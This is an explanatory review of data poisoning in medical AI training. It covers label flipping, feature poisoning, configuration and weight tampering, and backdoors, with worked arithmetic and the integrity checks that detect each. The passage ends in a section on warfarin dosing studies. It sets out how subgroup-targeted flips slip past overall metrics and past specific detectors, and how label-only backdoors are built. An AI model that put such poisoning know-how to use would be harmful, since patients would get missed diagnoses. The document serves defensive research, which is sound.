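# Label flipping, feature poisoning, and weight or configuration tampering in medical AI training: what each attack does and which integrity checks detect it

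## What goes into a medical model, and who can change it?

A medical AI model is a computer program that uses patient data, such as an X-ray image or a set of laboratory values, to estimate something, such as the probability of pneumonia. Developers supply many past cases with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit those answers. The training pipeline is all the work from collecting patient data to releasing the trained model, and a person who changes something in it can change the model's estimates for future patients.

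An attacker can change four things. Labels are the answers attached to the training examples, such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". Features are whatever the model learns from in the input: pixels, laboratory values, diagnosis codes. The configuration is the settings and scripts that control how the model is trained and used. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. Data poisoning means changing the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. The earliest known case, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates from 2006 and involved software that recognises computer worms. Label flipping is data poisoning that changes only the labels. Feature poisoning changes the inputs, and in a clean-label attack every altered example still has a label that looks correct.

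None of this requires planting false text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated that attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (word fragments) in a language model's training text with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. False text can reach a developer from the open internet, whereas scans, labels, settings and weights are mostly kept inside hospitals and companies, so who has access matters a good deal here.

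### How training turns data into weights

A pneumonia classifier from 2017 makes a convenient specimen, because its developers described it fully and others rebuilt it. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, started from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Their model takes an image $X$ and computes a probability $p$ of pneumonia. Training compares that probability with the label $y$, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, by means of a formula known as the loss:

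$$L(X,y) = -w_+ \, y \log p(Y=1|X) \; - \; w_- \, (1-y) \log p(Y=0|X)$$

The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer on the label. The factor $w_+$ is the share of negative images in the training set and $w_-$ is the share of positive ones, so the rare pneumonia cases count for more. For each batch of 16 images, the training program computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, and moves the weight a little that way.

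In this collection, 1.2% of the images carry a pneumonia label, which makes $w_+$ about 0.988 and $w_-$ about 0.012. Suppose the model gives a true pneumonia case a probability of only 0.1. With the right label, the loss is about 2.27, and training adjusts the model's weights strongly towards recognising the disease. If someone flips the label to 0, the loss falls to about 0.001, and training does almost nothing to correct the low probability.

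Each attack changes a different part of the formula, and each leaves the clinic with weights that training without tampering would not have produced. Label flipping changes $y$, and feature poisoning changes $X$. A person with access to the configuration can change $w_+$ and $w_-$, or replace the formula. A person who edits the finished weights changes the calculation of $p$ directly and needs no training run.

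### From scanner to clinic

An X-ray technician positions the patient and chooses the exposure, and the machine's software processes the image before anyone looks at it. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, researchers trained one network three times, with the same settings, on COVID-19 and control X-rays from different mixes of hospitals and machines. Adding images from a second hospital did not change performance on familiar data. Adding images from another manufacturer's machine lowered it by up to 8%, and models did not generalize between machines with different response functions (the curve that relates X-ray exposure to pixel brightness). So changing a machine setting can alter features without anyone opening an image file.

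Networks also learn features other than signs of disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the 2017 classifier with data from three hospital systems and found that a network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from the two larger ones. In the combined data from those two, 34.2% of one hospital's images and 1.2% of the other's showed pneumonia, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network can learn any feature that correlates with the label, and an attacker who adds a mark to images relies on this.

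The image next travels to the hospital's picture archive over DICOM, the standard protocol for medical images. DICOM does not require authentication. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 and found 3,979 DICOM services, excluding decoys, that lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. Where a service also has no authorisation controls, outsiders could store falsified records on it. The researchers tested only whether they could connect and did not try to store records. Their scan also does not show how many of these archives supply images for training.

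*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes two demonstrations that medical data can be altered. In 2018, Dameff and colleagues intercepted and changed messages in HL7, a format that hospital systems use to exchange data. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues inserted and removed signs of lung cancer in stored scans. Their paper, *CT-GAN* (2019), attributes the weakness partly to security policies that mostly address who may see patient data and neglect whether the data stay intact. The altered scans were meant to fool a radiologist, but they would also reach a model if a developer later trained it on that archive.

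The images are then labelled, by people or by software. Four radiologists read all 420 images in the CheXNet test set, but software extracted the training labels from written radiology reports. Zech and colleagues used labels produced in three ways in one study. Curators in Indiana had read the reports, the US National Institutes of Health had used hand-written language rules, and for Mount Sinai Hospital the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a text classifier to label the rest. A dishonest annotator of those 405 reports could have influenced the labels of about 42,000 images.

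Anyone who can edit the labelling software can also change the training labels. According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, the CheXpert labeller searches the report for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per finding. A mention that fits none of the categories counts as positive. Editing the phrase list or this default rule changes labels across the dataset the next time the labeller runs. Trained models, whose weights can also be changed, are now taking over this work. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* used a neural network, CheXbert, to label reports from a Veterans hospital, and *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* evaluated a large language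 model for the task.

A data engineer turns the stored images into training inputs. For CheXNet, this meant shrinking each image to 224 × 224 pixels, adjusting its brightness values to match ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs), and mirroring some images at random. The same script processes every image, so an edit to it affects the features of every image. The engineer also divides the patients into a training set, a validation set for choosing among versions of the model, and a test set for judging the final one. Someone who changes the validation or test labels can influence which version is chosen, or hide damage to the model, without altering the training set.

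Training seldom starts from random weights. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) started with ImageNet weights of a kind anyone can download from a public software library, and replaced only the last layer. An outside supplier thus provided nearly all the starting weights, and NIST warns that growing reliance on such pretrained models increases exposure to attacks through them. An engineer then chooses the loss function, the step size and the stopping rule. In the 2020 work, training stopped after three passes through the data without improvement on the validation set.

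Training produces a file of weights, which a vendor or the hospital's IT staff install together with a decision threshold, the probability above which the software reports pneumonia. Zech and colleagues set theirs so that the model would catch 95% of cases. Raising the threshold is a form of configuration tampering that makes the model miss more patients without changing its weights, so an attacker doesn't need access to training. Some developers later retrain the model on new images and reports from routine care, repeating the whole process.

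| Step | What can change | Who has access in ordinary work | What an attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Features | Technician, service engineer | That the images will go into training |
| Storage | Features; reports that supply labels | Archive administrator, vendor support | How to write to the archive |
| Labelling | Labels | Annotator, reporting radiologist, maintainer of the labelling software | What the labels mean |
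| Preprocessing | Features, division of patients | Data engineer | The script and its normal output |
| Starting weights | Weights | Outside supplier | Roughly what customers will build |
| Training | Configuration | Machine learning engineer, cloud provider | The code and its usual results |
| Release | Weights, threshold, label map | Vendor, hospital IT staff | The model's structure and file format |
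| Retraining | Any of these | All of these people | When retraining happens, and on which data |

### Attackers and their aims

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's structure and settings, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Flipping labels is a simple black-box method, but the attacker may have to flip a large share of the labels to ruin the whole model. To calculate the most damaging changes, an attacker may need white-box access or a substitute model to work them out on.

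Researchers disagree somewhat about who the attacker would be. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on health care AI, lists patients, practitioners, machine learning service providers, outside organisations such as insurers, and criminals. It assumes that clinicians and nurses can only query a model and alter the cases they submit to it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats insiders in routine roles as the main threat to the training data: radiology technicians, pathology staff, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators. Retraining explains much of the difference, because technicians can affect a model's weights if their hospital retrains it on its own archive, but not if the hospital buys a fixed model. *SoK* also notes that researchers typically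 assume a service provider might spy on data but would leave the model intact, an assumption that Abtahi and colleagues drop in one of their scenarios.

Some attackers want untargeted damage, which makes the model too inaccurate overall to use. NIST observes that monitoring ordinary accuracy usually catches this because accuracy drops sharply. Targeted damage affects one disease or one subgroup (patients who share a characteristic such as sex, age band or hospital) and is much easier to miss. For example, if a subgroup makes up 5% of all pneumonia patients and its false negative rate (the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as healthy) rises from 10% to 50% while everyone else's stays at 10%, the overall rate rises only to 12%.

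A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. The model can score well on every normal case, but the attacker has to get the trigger into both the training data and the patient's image at the time of use. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) pairs label flipping with general degradation and backdoors with targeted harm. This pairing is common in experiments, but it is more a research convention than a limit on attackers, since NIST also describes label flipping as an effective way to target chosen cases or a whole subgroup.

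Defenders can use three kinds of check. A cryptographic check tests whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash or signature. A statistical check tests whether any examples, updates or weights don't fit with the rest. A behavioural check tests whether the trained model gives the right outputs on selected test cases.

### How far the threat is established

The evidence that someone could poison a medical model is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has done so. Research is also uneven. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed dealt with altering inputs to a finished model, and that 41.1% concerned diagnosis from images while only 2% concerned disease risk prediction.

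Abtahi and colleagues offer a broad, recent threat analysis of poisoning in health care, with no new experiments. They selected 41 studies from 2019 to 2025, extracted how many altered examples attacks needed and how often they worked, and applied the results to eight hypothetical scenarios. These include imaging, clinical language models, organ allocation, the supply of pretrained models, and federated learning, in which hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Each scenario has a confidence rating of high (direct support from experiments relevant to health care), medium (support from similar studies in related fields) or low (extrapolation with significant uncertainty). Five scenarios are rated medium, three low and none high.

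In one of the medium scenarios, an insider with access to the picture archive slips 250 to 300 altered images into a million-image dataset during routine retraining of a pneumonia classifier much like the one above. The model then begins to miss pneumonia in particular demographic groups. The scenario depends on the claim that a few hundred examples are enough regardless of the dataset's size. Abtahi and colleagues support this claim by citing two general studies of backdoors in neural networks, from 2018 and 2019, and their own analysis of hospital workflow.

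They estimate, from expert judgement, that such an attack would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and manipulation of organ allocation for 3 to 5 years, partly because privacy rules complicate comparisons across patients. They describe the scenarios as "not documented incidents", and Abtahi answered no when asked in Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) whether this is happening in health care now. Their standard attacker can alter data but has no access to model code or training systems, so the analysis largely leaves out tampering with settings, even though an engineer could do it with ordinary access.

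## What do flipped labels do to a medical model?

How much harm flipped labels do depends on which labels change and in which direction, and some of the answer follows from arithmetic alone.

### How flips change the probability a model learns

Among X-rays that look alike to the model, a share $p$ truly show pneumonia and a share $q$ are labelled positive. If the loss has no class weights, training pushes the model's estimate $\hat p$ for these images towards $q$, because the average loss, $-q\log\hat p-(1-q)\log(1-\hat p)$, is smallest when $\hat p=q$. With correct labels, $q$ equals $p$.

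Now suppose an attacker picks a random share $r$ of the positive labels and flips them to negative. Out of 100 such images, $100p$ should carry a positive label and only $100(1-r)p$ still do, so the model learns

$$q=(1-r)\,p$$

An attacker can also flip labels in both directions with the same probability $s$, which is how *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* defines label flipping. A positive label then belongs either to a sick patient whose label survived or to a healthy patient whose label the attacker changed:

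$$q=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p)=s+(1-2s)\,p$$

If $p$ is 0.5, $q$ is also 0.5 for any $s$. If $s$ is below 0.5, two-way flips move all other estimates towards 0.5 but never across it. With $s=0.2$, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and an estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.26, so a model that reports pneumonia above 0.5 makes the same decisions as before.

Flipping positive labels to negative pulls every estimate towards zero. When half of the positive labels are flipped ($r=0.5$), a patient whose estimate should be 0.9 gets 0.45, which is below the decision threshold of 0.5, so the model misses the disease. In general, the model flags only patients whose true probability is above $0.5/(1-r)$. That is 0.67 when a quarter of the positive labels are flipped. When half are flipped it is 1, so the model flags nobody.

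Two-way flips do harm when the decision threshold is not 0.5. If a clinic sets the threshold at 0.1 to catch more cases, and $s$ is 0.1, a healthy patient whose estimate should be 0.01 gets 0.108. The software would then report pneumonia in practically everyone.

Neither kind of flip changes how the model ranks patients (again with $s$ below one half). The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Multiplying every score by $1-r$ doesn't change these comparisons, so a model can keep the same AUROC and still miss every patient with the disease at a threshold of 0.5.

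These formulas describe a model that has learned the average label perfectly from unlimited data. In real training, flips leave fewer correct examples of the disease to learn from. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also points out that large networks can memorise individual poisoned examples. A network that memorises wrong labels doesn't average over them, so the AUROC may drop a little in practice. An engineer can get much the same effect as one-way flipping, without changing any labels, by lowering the weight of positive cases in the loss.

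### When only one group's labels change

An attacker who wants to harm one group of patients can flip positive labels in that group only. Whether the harm stays there depends on whether the model can tell from the image who belongs to the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the learned probability as an average over groups, with weights that reflect how likely the image is to come from each. Call the weight for the target group $g$. If $p$ would otherwise be the same for both groups, flipping a share $r$ of the target group's positive labels gives

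$$q=g(1-r)\,p+(1-g)\,p=(1-rg)\,p$$

If the images contain no sign of group membership, $g$ is the group's share of the patients. For a group that makes up 6% of patients, with half of its positive labels flipped, every patient's estimate shrinks by 3%, which hardly matters. If the images clearly show membership, $g$ is close to 1 for members and close to 0 for everyone else, so members' estimates fall to about $(1-r)p$ while other patients' estimates stay nearly correct.

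In experiments that first appeared in 2023, Jones and Glocker flipped one patient group's labels in eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient characteristic such as age, sex or race. They randomly relabelled 25% of the group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on clean labels. They also measured how well a separate classifier could identify a patient's group. Where its AUROC was below 0.9 (it was 0.642 for sex in one set of retinal photographs), they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the models lost more accuracy on the mislabelled group as the groups became easier to tell apart, but mostly kept their accuracy on the other group. The classifier scored above 0.9 for age, sex and race in chest X-rays, which makes them a good target for this kind of attack.

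*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied labelling errors, but it changed labels the way an attacker would. Its model sorts mammograms into dense and non-dense breast tissue. The researchers grouped the images by the three manufacturers of the X-ray machines, which a network could tell apart perfectly. In one subgroup at a time, they relabelled as non-dense 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories. Fujifilm machines supplied only 2.7% of the images. Changing labels in that subgroup lowered its sensitivity (the share of positive cases that the model finds) from 0.923 to 0.750, while sensitivity for the other two manufacturers changed by no more than one percentage point.

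Hologic machines supplied 89% of the images. For these, the damage depended on which labels the researchers used to set the threshold, which they chose to give 10% false positives in the validation set. With clean validation labels, sensitivity fell only from 0.915 to 0.898. With validation labels that had the same errors as the training labels, it fell to 0.518. This happened because about a fifth of the Hologic images labeled negative were really dense, and the model still gave many of them high scores. These counted as false positives, so the threshold had to go up a long way to keep the apparent rate at 10%.

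The same thing happened when the researchers assigned images to three subgroups at random, so that no model could distinguish them. Altering the labels in one subgroup made almost no difference when the validation set was clean, but lowered sensitivity in all three by about nine percentage points when the validation set was altered too. A hospital can therefore undo much of the harm from flips that affect most of its patients if it sets the threshold using trustworthy validation labels. This doesn't work for a small group that the model can distinguish from other patients, and sensitivity for Fujifilm patients still fell by 17 points with a clean validation set.

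### A deliberate attack on pneumonia labels

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) had already tested one-way flipping as an attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They used 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia detection challenge and trained a DenseNet121, a standard image network, starting from ImageNet weights. In each experiment they picked one demographic group and flipped a random 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its positive labels to "no finding". They tested 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. They altered the training and validation labels, left the test labels clean, and repeated every experiment over five different splits of the data.

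The study's main outcome is the false negative rate. The study uses Youden's J to turn the model's probabilities into decisions. This rule picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly classifies as healthy).

To compare groups, they defined a measure of vulnerability, written $\nu$. For each flip rate $r$ they took the difference $y$ between the group's false negative rate and the rate for all patients together. They then fitted a logistic curve to these differences,

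$$y\sim\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha-\nu r}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the intercept. A positive $\nu$ means that the group falls behind the overall figure as more labels flip, and a larger value means that it falls behind faster. The number can't be converted into missed patients. It is also relative. When the researchers flipped women's labels, $\nu$ was 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men, which means that men did better compared with the overall rate, and not necessarily better than before the attack.

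The table gives the value for each target group on the RSNA test images and on two outside collections, CheXpert (191,023 frontal X-rays) and MIMIC (230,711).

| Target group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Age 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Age 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Age 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Age 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

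The researchers left patients over 80 out of their conclusions because there were too few of them. Among the combined groups, male patients under 20 had the highest value (3.16) and female patients under 20 the lowest (−0.18).

The difference between women and men probably means little. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and men had the higher value in both. The age result is more consistent. In all three networks, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least.

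The harm mostly carried over to the outside collections. A model that learned from the RSNA images to miss pneumonia in 60-to-80-year-olds also missed it in that age group in the outside collections. The group makes up 24% of the RSNA training images but 39% of CheXpert and 41% of MIMIC, so an attack on a minority of the training data can affect a much larger share of patients where the model is used. The outside collections contain no children and very few images of patients under 20, so the negative values for that group are not evidence of safety.

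The harm also spread to groups that resemble the target. Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 gave a $\nu$ of 1.74 for those aged 40 to 60, and flipping labels for male patients under 20 gave 2.45 for female patients of the same age. The oddest result came from flipping labels for female patients under 20, which gave a $\nu$ of −0.18 for that group and 1.99 for male patients under 20. Some of that may be chance, since the training set had only about 430 images of female patients under 20. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute spillover to shared features such as anatomy. This fits the formula above, since a network that can't tell two groups apart has to treat them alike. An auditor who finds a high false negative rate in one group therefore can't conclude that someone changed that group's labels.

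The researchers list several limits. They attacked only one group at a time. Their training set was small, so the models may have generalised poorly to the outside images for reasons unrelated to the attack. The value of $\nu$ depends on the make-up of the test set and can be wrong for small groups. Patients over 80, for example, had a $\nu$ of only 0.89 despite a large gap in false negative rate. The number of flips the attack needed also matters. The clearest changes the researchers describe in words are between flipping no labels and flipping 75% of a group's positive labels, which are a small part of the whole dataset but most of what the model can learn about disease in that group.

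### Can anyone detect it?

The title of the 2024 work describes these attacks as "undetectable", meaning that the target group's results get worse while the overall results stay about the same. This claim is about tests that measure overall results, and a hypothetical example shows its limits.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 X-rays, of which 2,500 are positive. A subgroup of 600 patients has 150 of the positives, and someone flips 75 of those to negative, which changes 0.75% of the dataset's labels. Suppose the model's sensitivity then falls from 80% to 40% in the subgroup and stays at 80% for everyone else. In a test set with the same make-up, the model now finds 1,940 of the 2,500 positives instead of 2,000. Overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 77.6%, and accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points.

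A realistic test set would be smaller, say 2,000 images with 500 positives, 30 of them in the subgroup. With 500 positives, chance alone can move a sensitivity of 80% by about 3.5 points either way, so a fall to 77.6% would not stand out. In the subgroup, the model now finds 12 of the 30 patients instead of 24, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain. Testing sensitivity in the subgroup would therefore reveal the attack, even with only 30 patients.

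*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives a general rule that if a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the examples, complete failure on that class can lower overall accuracy by at most $\beta$. In its experiment on vehicles, flipping 48 training labels (0.5%) from truck to car led the model to classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. These figures are not quite consistent. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so accuracy should have dropped by nearly 3 points unless the model already got most trucks wrong or improved elsewhere. The rule doesn't depend on the experiment, and it applies equally to a subgroup of patients.

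Some subgroup tests would still miss the harm. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, women's AUROC did not change significantly between no flips and 75% flips, but their false negative rate rose significantly. The one-way formula predicts this, so an audit should measure sensitivity at the threshold the clinic uses. Patients under 20 started with a lower false negative rate than the average patient. With half of their positive labels flipped, their rate was still 4 points below the average, and it rose above the average only somewhere between 50% and 75%. An auditor who checks whether any group does worse than average could therefore pass this model. Comparing each group with its own result from an earlier, trusted model would give the auditor a better chance of noticing the harm.

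All of this assumes clean test labels, which Kulkarni and colleagues had because they did not alter them. If the same annotator or software labels the test set, those labels may be wrong as well. When random flips make half of the subgroup's positive test labels wrong, the patients still labeled positive are a random sample of its sick patients, so the model will still miss the same proportion of them. Accuracy becomes misleading, however, because every missed patient with a flipped label counts as a correct answer. A hospital also needs to know which group each patient belongs to, and Kulkarni and colleagues note that many datasets lack this information.

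They did not test any defence. They cite mixed results for defences against a related attack and leave the question to future work. They found only that the attack doesn't show up in the usual overall figures, so "undetectable" is too strong a word. Their experiments don't address whether someone could find the flipped labels directly, for instance by re-reading a sample of the images.

### Random flips and chosen flips

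In all the medical imaging experiments above, the researchers chose a group and then flipped labels within it at random, either individually or by patient. Work outside medicine shows how much stronger an attack can be when the attacker chooses which individual labels to flip.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares random label flips with backdoors. It uses small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST), with 8,000 training images from each. It includes no medical data or deep networks. The flips gave 5, 10 or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. At 20%, accuracy on digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0% for logistic regression and from 84.0% to 79.1% for a linear support vector machine, two simple models that separate classes with straight boundaries. Accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.0% for a random forest, which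 combines the votes of many decision trees.

The two-way formula helps to explain why the forest held up. With ten classes and random wrong labels at rate $s$, a class with true probability $p$ gets

$$q=\frac{s}{9}+\left(1-\frac{10s}{9}\right)p$$

and the most probable class stays the most probable until $s$ reaches 0.9. A model that learned these averages perfectly would not make a single extra mistake at 20%. The losses of the two simpler models therefore come from how they fit a limited amount of noisy data.

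For the backdoors, the researchers added a white square to the same shares of images and relabelled them as class 0. The models assigned between 96.7% and 100% of test images with the square to class 0. On normal images, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points for digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for clothes. The paper concludes that label flipping is the more visible attack. That holds for random flips across all classes, but the pneumonia experiments show that it doesn't hold for flips in one group.

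The same comparison traces the idea of choosing the most damaging training examples to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, who showed in 2012 that carefully crafted training points could raise the error of a support vector machine. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied how much damage an attacker can do by changing only labels. Their attacker sees the model at every step of training, works out which label changes would turn that step furthest from its proper direction, and makes those changes within a fixed budget. Their proof that this choice is the best possible covers only a single training step of a simple linear model, not the whole training run. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and the damage was measurable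 with 5% of the labels changed. A small neural network was also vulnerable.

In a simpler test on two digits, access to more examples mattered more than the number of flips. For the same number of flips, an attacker who could choose among many examples tended to do more damage than one who flipped most of the labels in a small batch. If this carries over to hospitals, someone who maintains labelling software for a whole archive is more dangerous than an annotator with a single pile of reports.

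However, the attacker in this experiment has far more access than a dishonest annotator. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker chooses labels again in every round, whereas an annotator submits them once, before training, and never sees the model's weights. The attacker is much more like a participant in joint training, such as one hospital among many. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi outline how an attacker with less knowledge could use a substitute model. They also say that earlier label-only methods for ruining a model typically assumed control of at least 85% of the labels or access to the validation set.

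Flipping carefully chosen labels can also create a backdoor. The usual method adds the trigger to some training images and relabels them, but Jha, Hayase and Oh showed in 2023 that changing labels is enough. As *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes their method, the attacker first trains helper models on a private copy of the data with the trigger added and records how training proceeds. The attacker uses that record to choose which labels to change in the real dataset, so that a model trained on it learns the same backdoor from unaltered images. To use the backdoor, the attacker only has to add the trigger to the patient's image.

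The new labels don't follow a simple pattern. In one test meant to make the model classify trucks with the trigger as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on pictures of trucks, and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". A check that looks for wrong labels in only one class, or for only one wrong label, would miss some of them. A check on the image files would find nothing, because the images are unchanged.

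These tests used everyday pictures. In *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, Imam (2024) chose which labels to change in a medical dataset, though by a simple rule. He took records for predicting stroke, in which age was the most important feature, and relabelled 25 two-year-olds as being at risk. The random forest's accuracy stayed at 88% and logistic regression's at 72%, while the support vector machine's fell from 76% to 74%. The explanations changed more than the predictions. For example, one tool that ranks features by their influence put body mass index second before the attack and gender second after it.

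Imam's figures provide little evidence about harm to patients, because he scored the models on data that included the false labels. The number of positive cases in his results rises from 173 before the attack to 190 after it, so a model could be marked correct for predicting a stroke in a healthy toddler. The models were also weak before the attack, when only 12% of the random forest's stroke warnings were correct.

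## How can flipped labels be told from ordinary labelling errors?

Nobody can tell from a single X-ray whether a wrong label was flipped deliberately or entered by mistake. An image that shows pneumonia but is labelled "no finding" could be either. Only the pattern across many labels can point to an attacker: how many are wrong, in which direction, and for which patients. To recognise such a pattern, a hospital has to know what its ordinary errors look like, and medical datasets contain many of them.

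### Wrong labels without an attacker

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compares two sets of labels for 26,684 chest X-rays that Kulkarni and colleagues later used in their attack on pneumonia labels. Software extracted the first set from radiologists' written reports. A board of radiologists produced the second by looking at every image again and marking any opacity (a pale area in the lung) that suggested pneumonia.

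| Label from the report | Images | Radiologists marked a pneumonia-like opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 808 | 367 (45%) |
| Consolidation or infiltration, but not pneumonia | 12,539 | 3,988 (32%) |
| Other diseases only | 6,668 | 1,101 (17%) |
| No finding | 6,669 | 556 (8%) |

The radiologists contradicted more than half of the pneumonia labels and one in twelve of the "no finding" labels. The second row is ambiguous because consolidation and infiltration may or may not mean pneumonia. Excluding that row, the two sets of labels disagree on 2,098 of 14,145 images, or 15%. Not all of these disagreements are mistakes, because an opacity that looks like pneumonia is not enough for a diagnosis, and the doctor who wrote the report may have known things about the patient that the image doesn't show.

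The errors also lean the way an attacker's would. Of the 6,012 images with a pneumonia-like opacity, 1,657 (28%) had a report label that mentioned neither pneumonia nor consolidation nor infiltration. That is slightly more than the 25% of positive labels that Jones and Glocker flipped on purpose in one patient group. (Bernhardt and colleagues give a noise rate of 12.6% for the dataset they built from these images, but this isn't a natural rate. It includes about 1,250 labels that they flipped themselves in the ambiguous row.)

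Misreading software is only one source of error. Radiologists disagree, and some images whose final label was "no opacity" had an opacity marked by at least one reader. Annotators may also lack expertise. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* describes surgical recordings whose whole-video labels already contained many errors, and copying those labels to individual frames added more.

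Honest errors are harder to find than random ones because people usually mislabel the images that are hard to read. In a test on everyday photographs with 40% wrong labels, Bernhardt and colleagues used a model to select a tenth of the images for relabelling. Of the selected images, 97.5% had wrong labels when the errors were random, compared with 86.8% when the errors depended on the image.

### Asking the neighbours, or a second model

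The simplest statistical check compares each image's label with the labels of similar images. A neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. For each image, a program finds, say, the ten images with the closest lists and flags the label if most of the ten have a different one. The network should preferably be trained without labels, because false labels could distort the lists.

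Comparing each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours catches scattered flips, because most of the neighbours' labels are still correct. The check works less well when a large share of one subgroup's labels has been flipped. Suppose each pneumonia image's ten nearest neighbours are all pneumonia patients from the same subgroup, and the check flags a label when at least six neighbours disagree with it. If someone has flipped a quarter of the subgroup's positive labels, the check catches 92% of the flips. If someone has flipped half, it catches only 38% and wrongly flags the same share of the untouched positive labels.

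The neighbour check works best on the flips that do the least harm. If the network can't distinguish the subgroup from other patients, the neighbours come from the whole dataset, where nearly all the labels are intact, so the flips stand out. But flips in such a subgroup do little harm.

Confident learning uses predictions from trained models instead. The program divides the dataset into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this until every image has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Then it sets a threshold for each class. For pneumonia, the threshold is the average probability of pneumonia that the models give to images labelled as pneumonia. If an image labelled negative reaches the pneumonia threshold, the program flags its label as probably wrong. If an image reaches both thresholds, the program chooses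 the class with the higher probability. Because the thresholds are based on the models' own averages, the method tolerates models whose probabilities are generally too high or too low.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. Flips concentrated in one subgroup break this assumption. Suppose the threshold for flagging a missed pneumonia label is 0.8, and the model should give a patient an estimate of 0.9. If an attacker has flipped half of the positive labels in the patient's subgroup and the model can recognise the subgroup, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the false label is not flagged. Flipping only a quarter lowers the estimate to 0.675, which is still too low. In this example, the method catches the false label only if the attacker has flipped less than about 11% of the subgroup's positive labels. Setting a separate threshold for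 each subgroup should help, because the flips lower the subgroup's threshold along with its estimates. In the half-flipped case, the threshold falls to about 0.4, and the patient's estimate of 0.45 exceeds it. However, the auditor has to know which subgroups to separate, and each needs enough patients to give a stable threshold.

### Trimming, and two studies of warfarin doses

A third check removes the examples the model fits worst during training, on the theory that false labels produce large errors. Researchers have tested it on dosing for warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much causes bleeding, and too little allows clots. The label is a dose, so flipping it means replacing a low dose with a high one or the reverse.

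Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, trained models to predict a patient's weekly dose from demographic details, other medicines and two genes. Their attacker goes beyond label flipping by adding false records and choosing both the patient details and the doses to do the most damage. When false records made up 20% of the training data, the dose predicted by LASSO, a common kind of linear model, changed by 139% or more for half of the patients. With 8% false records, the change was still about 75% for half of the patients.

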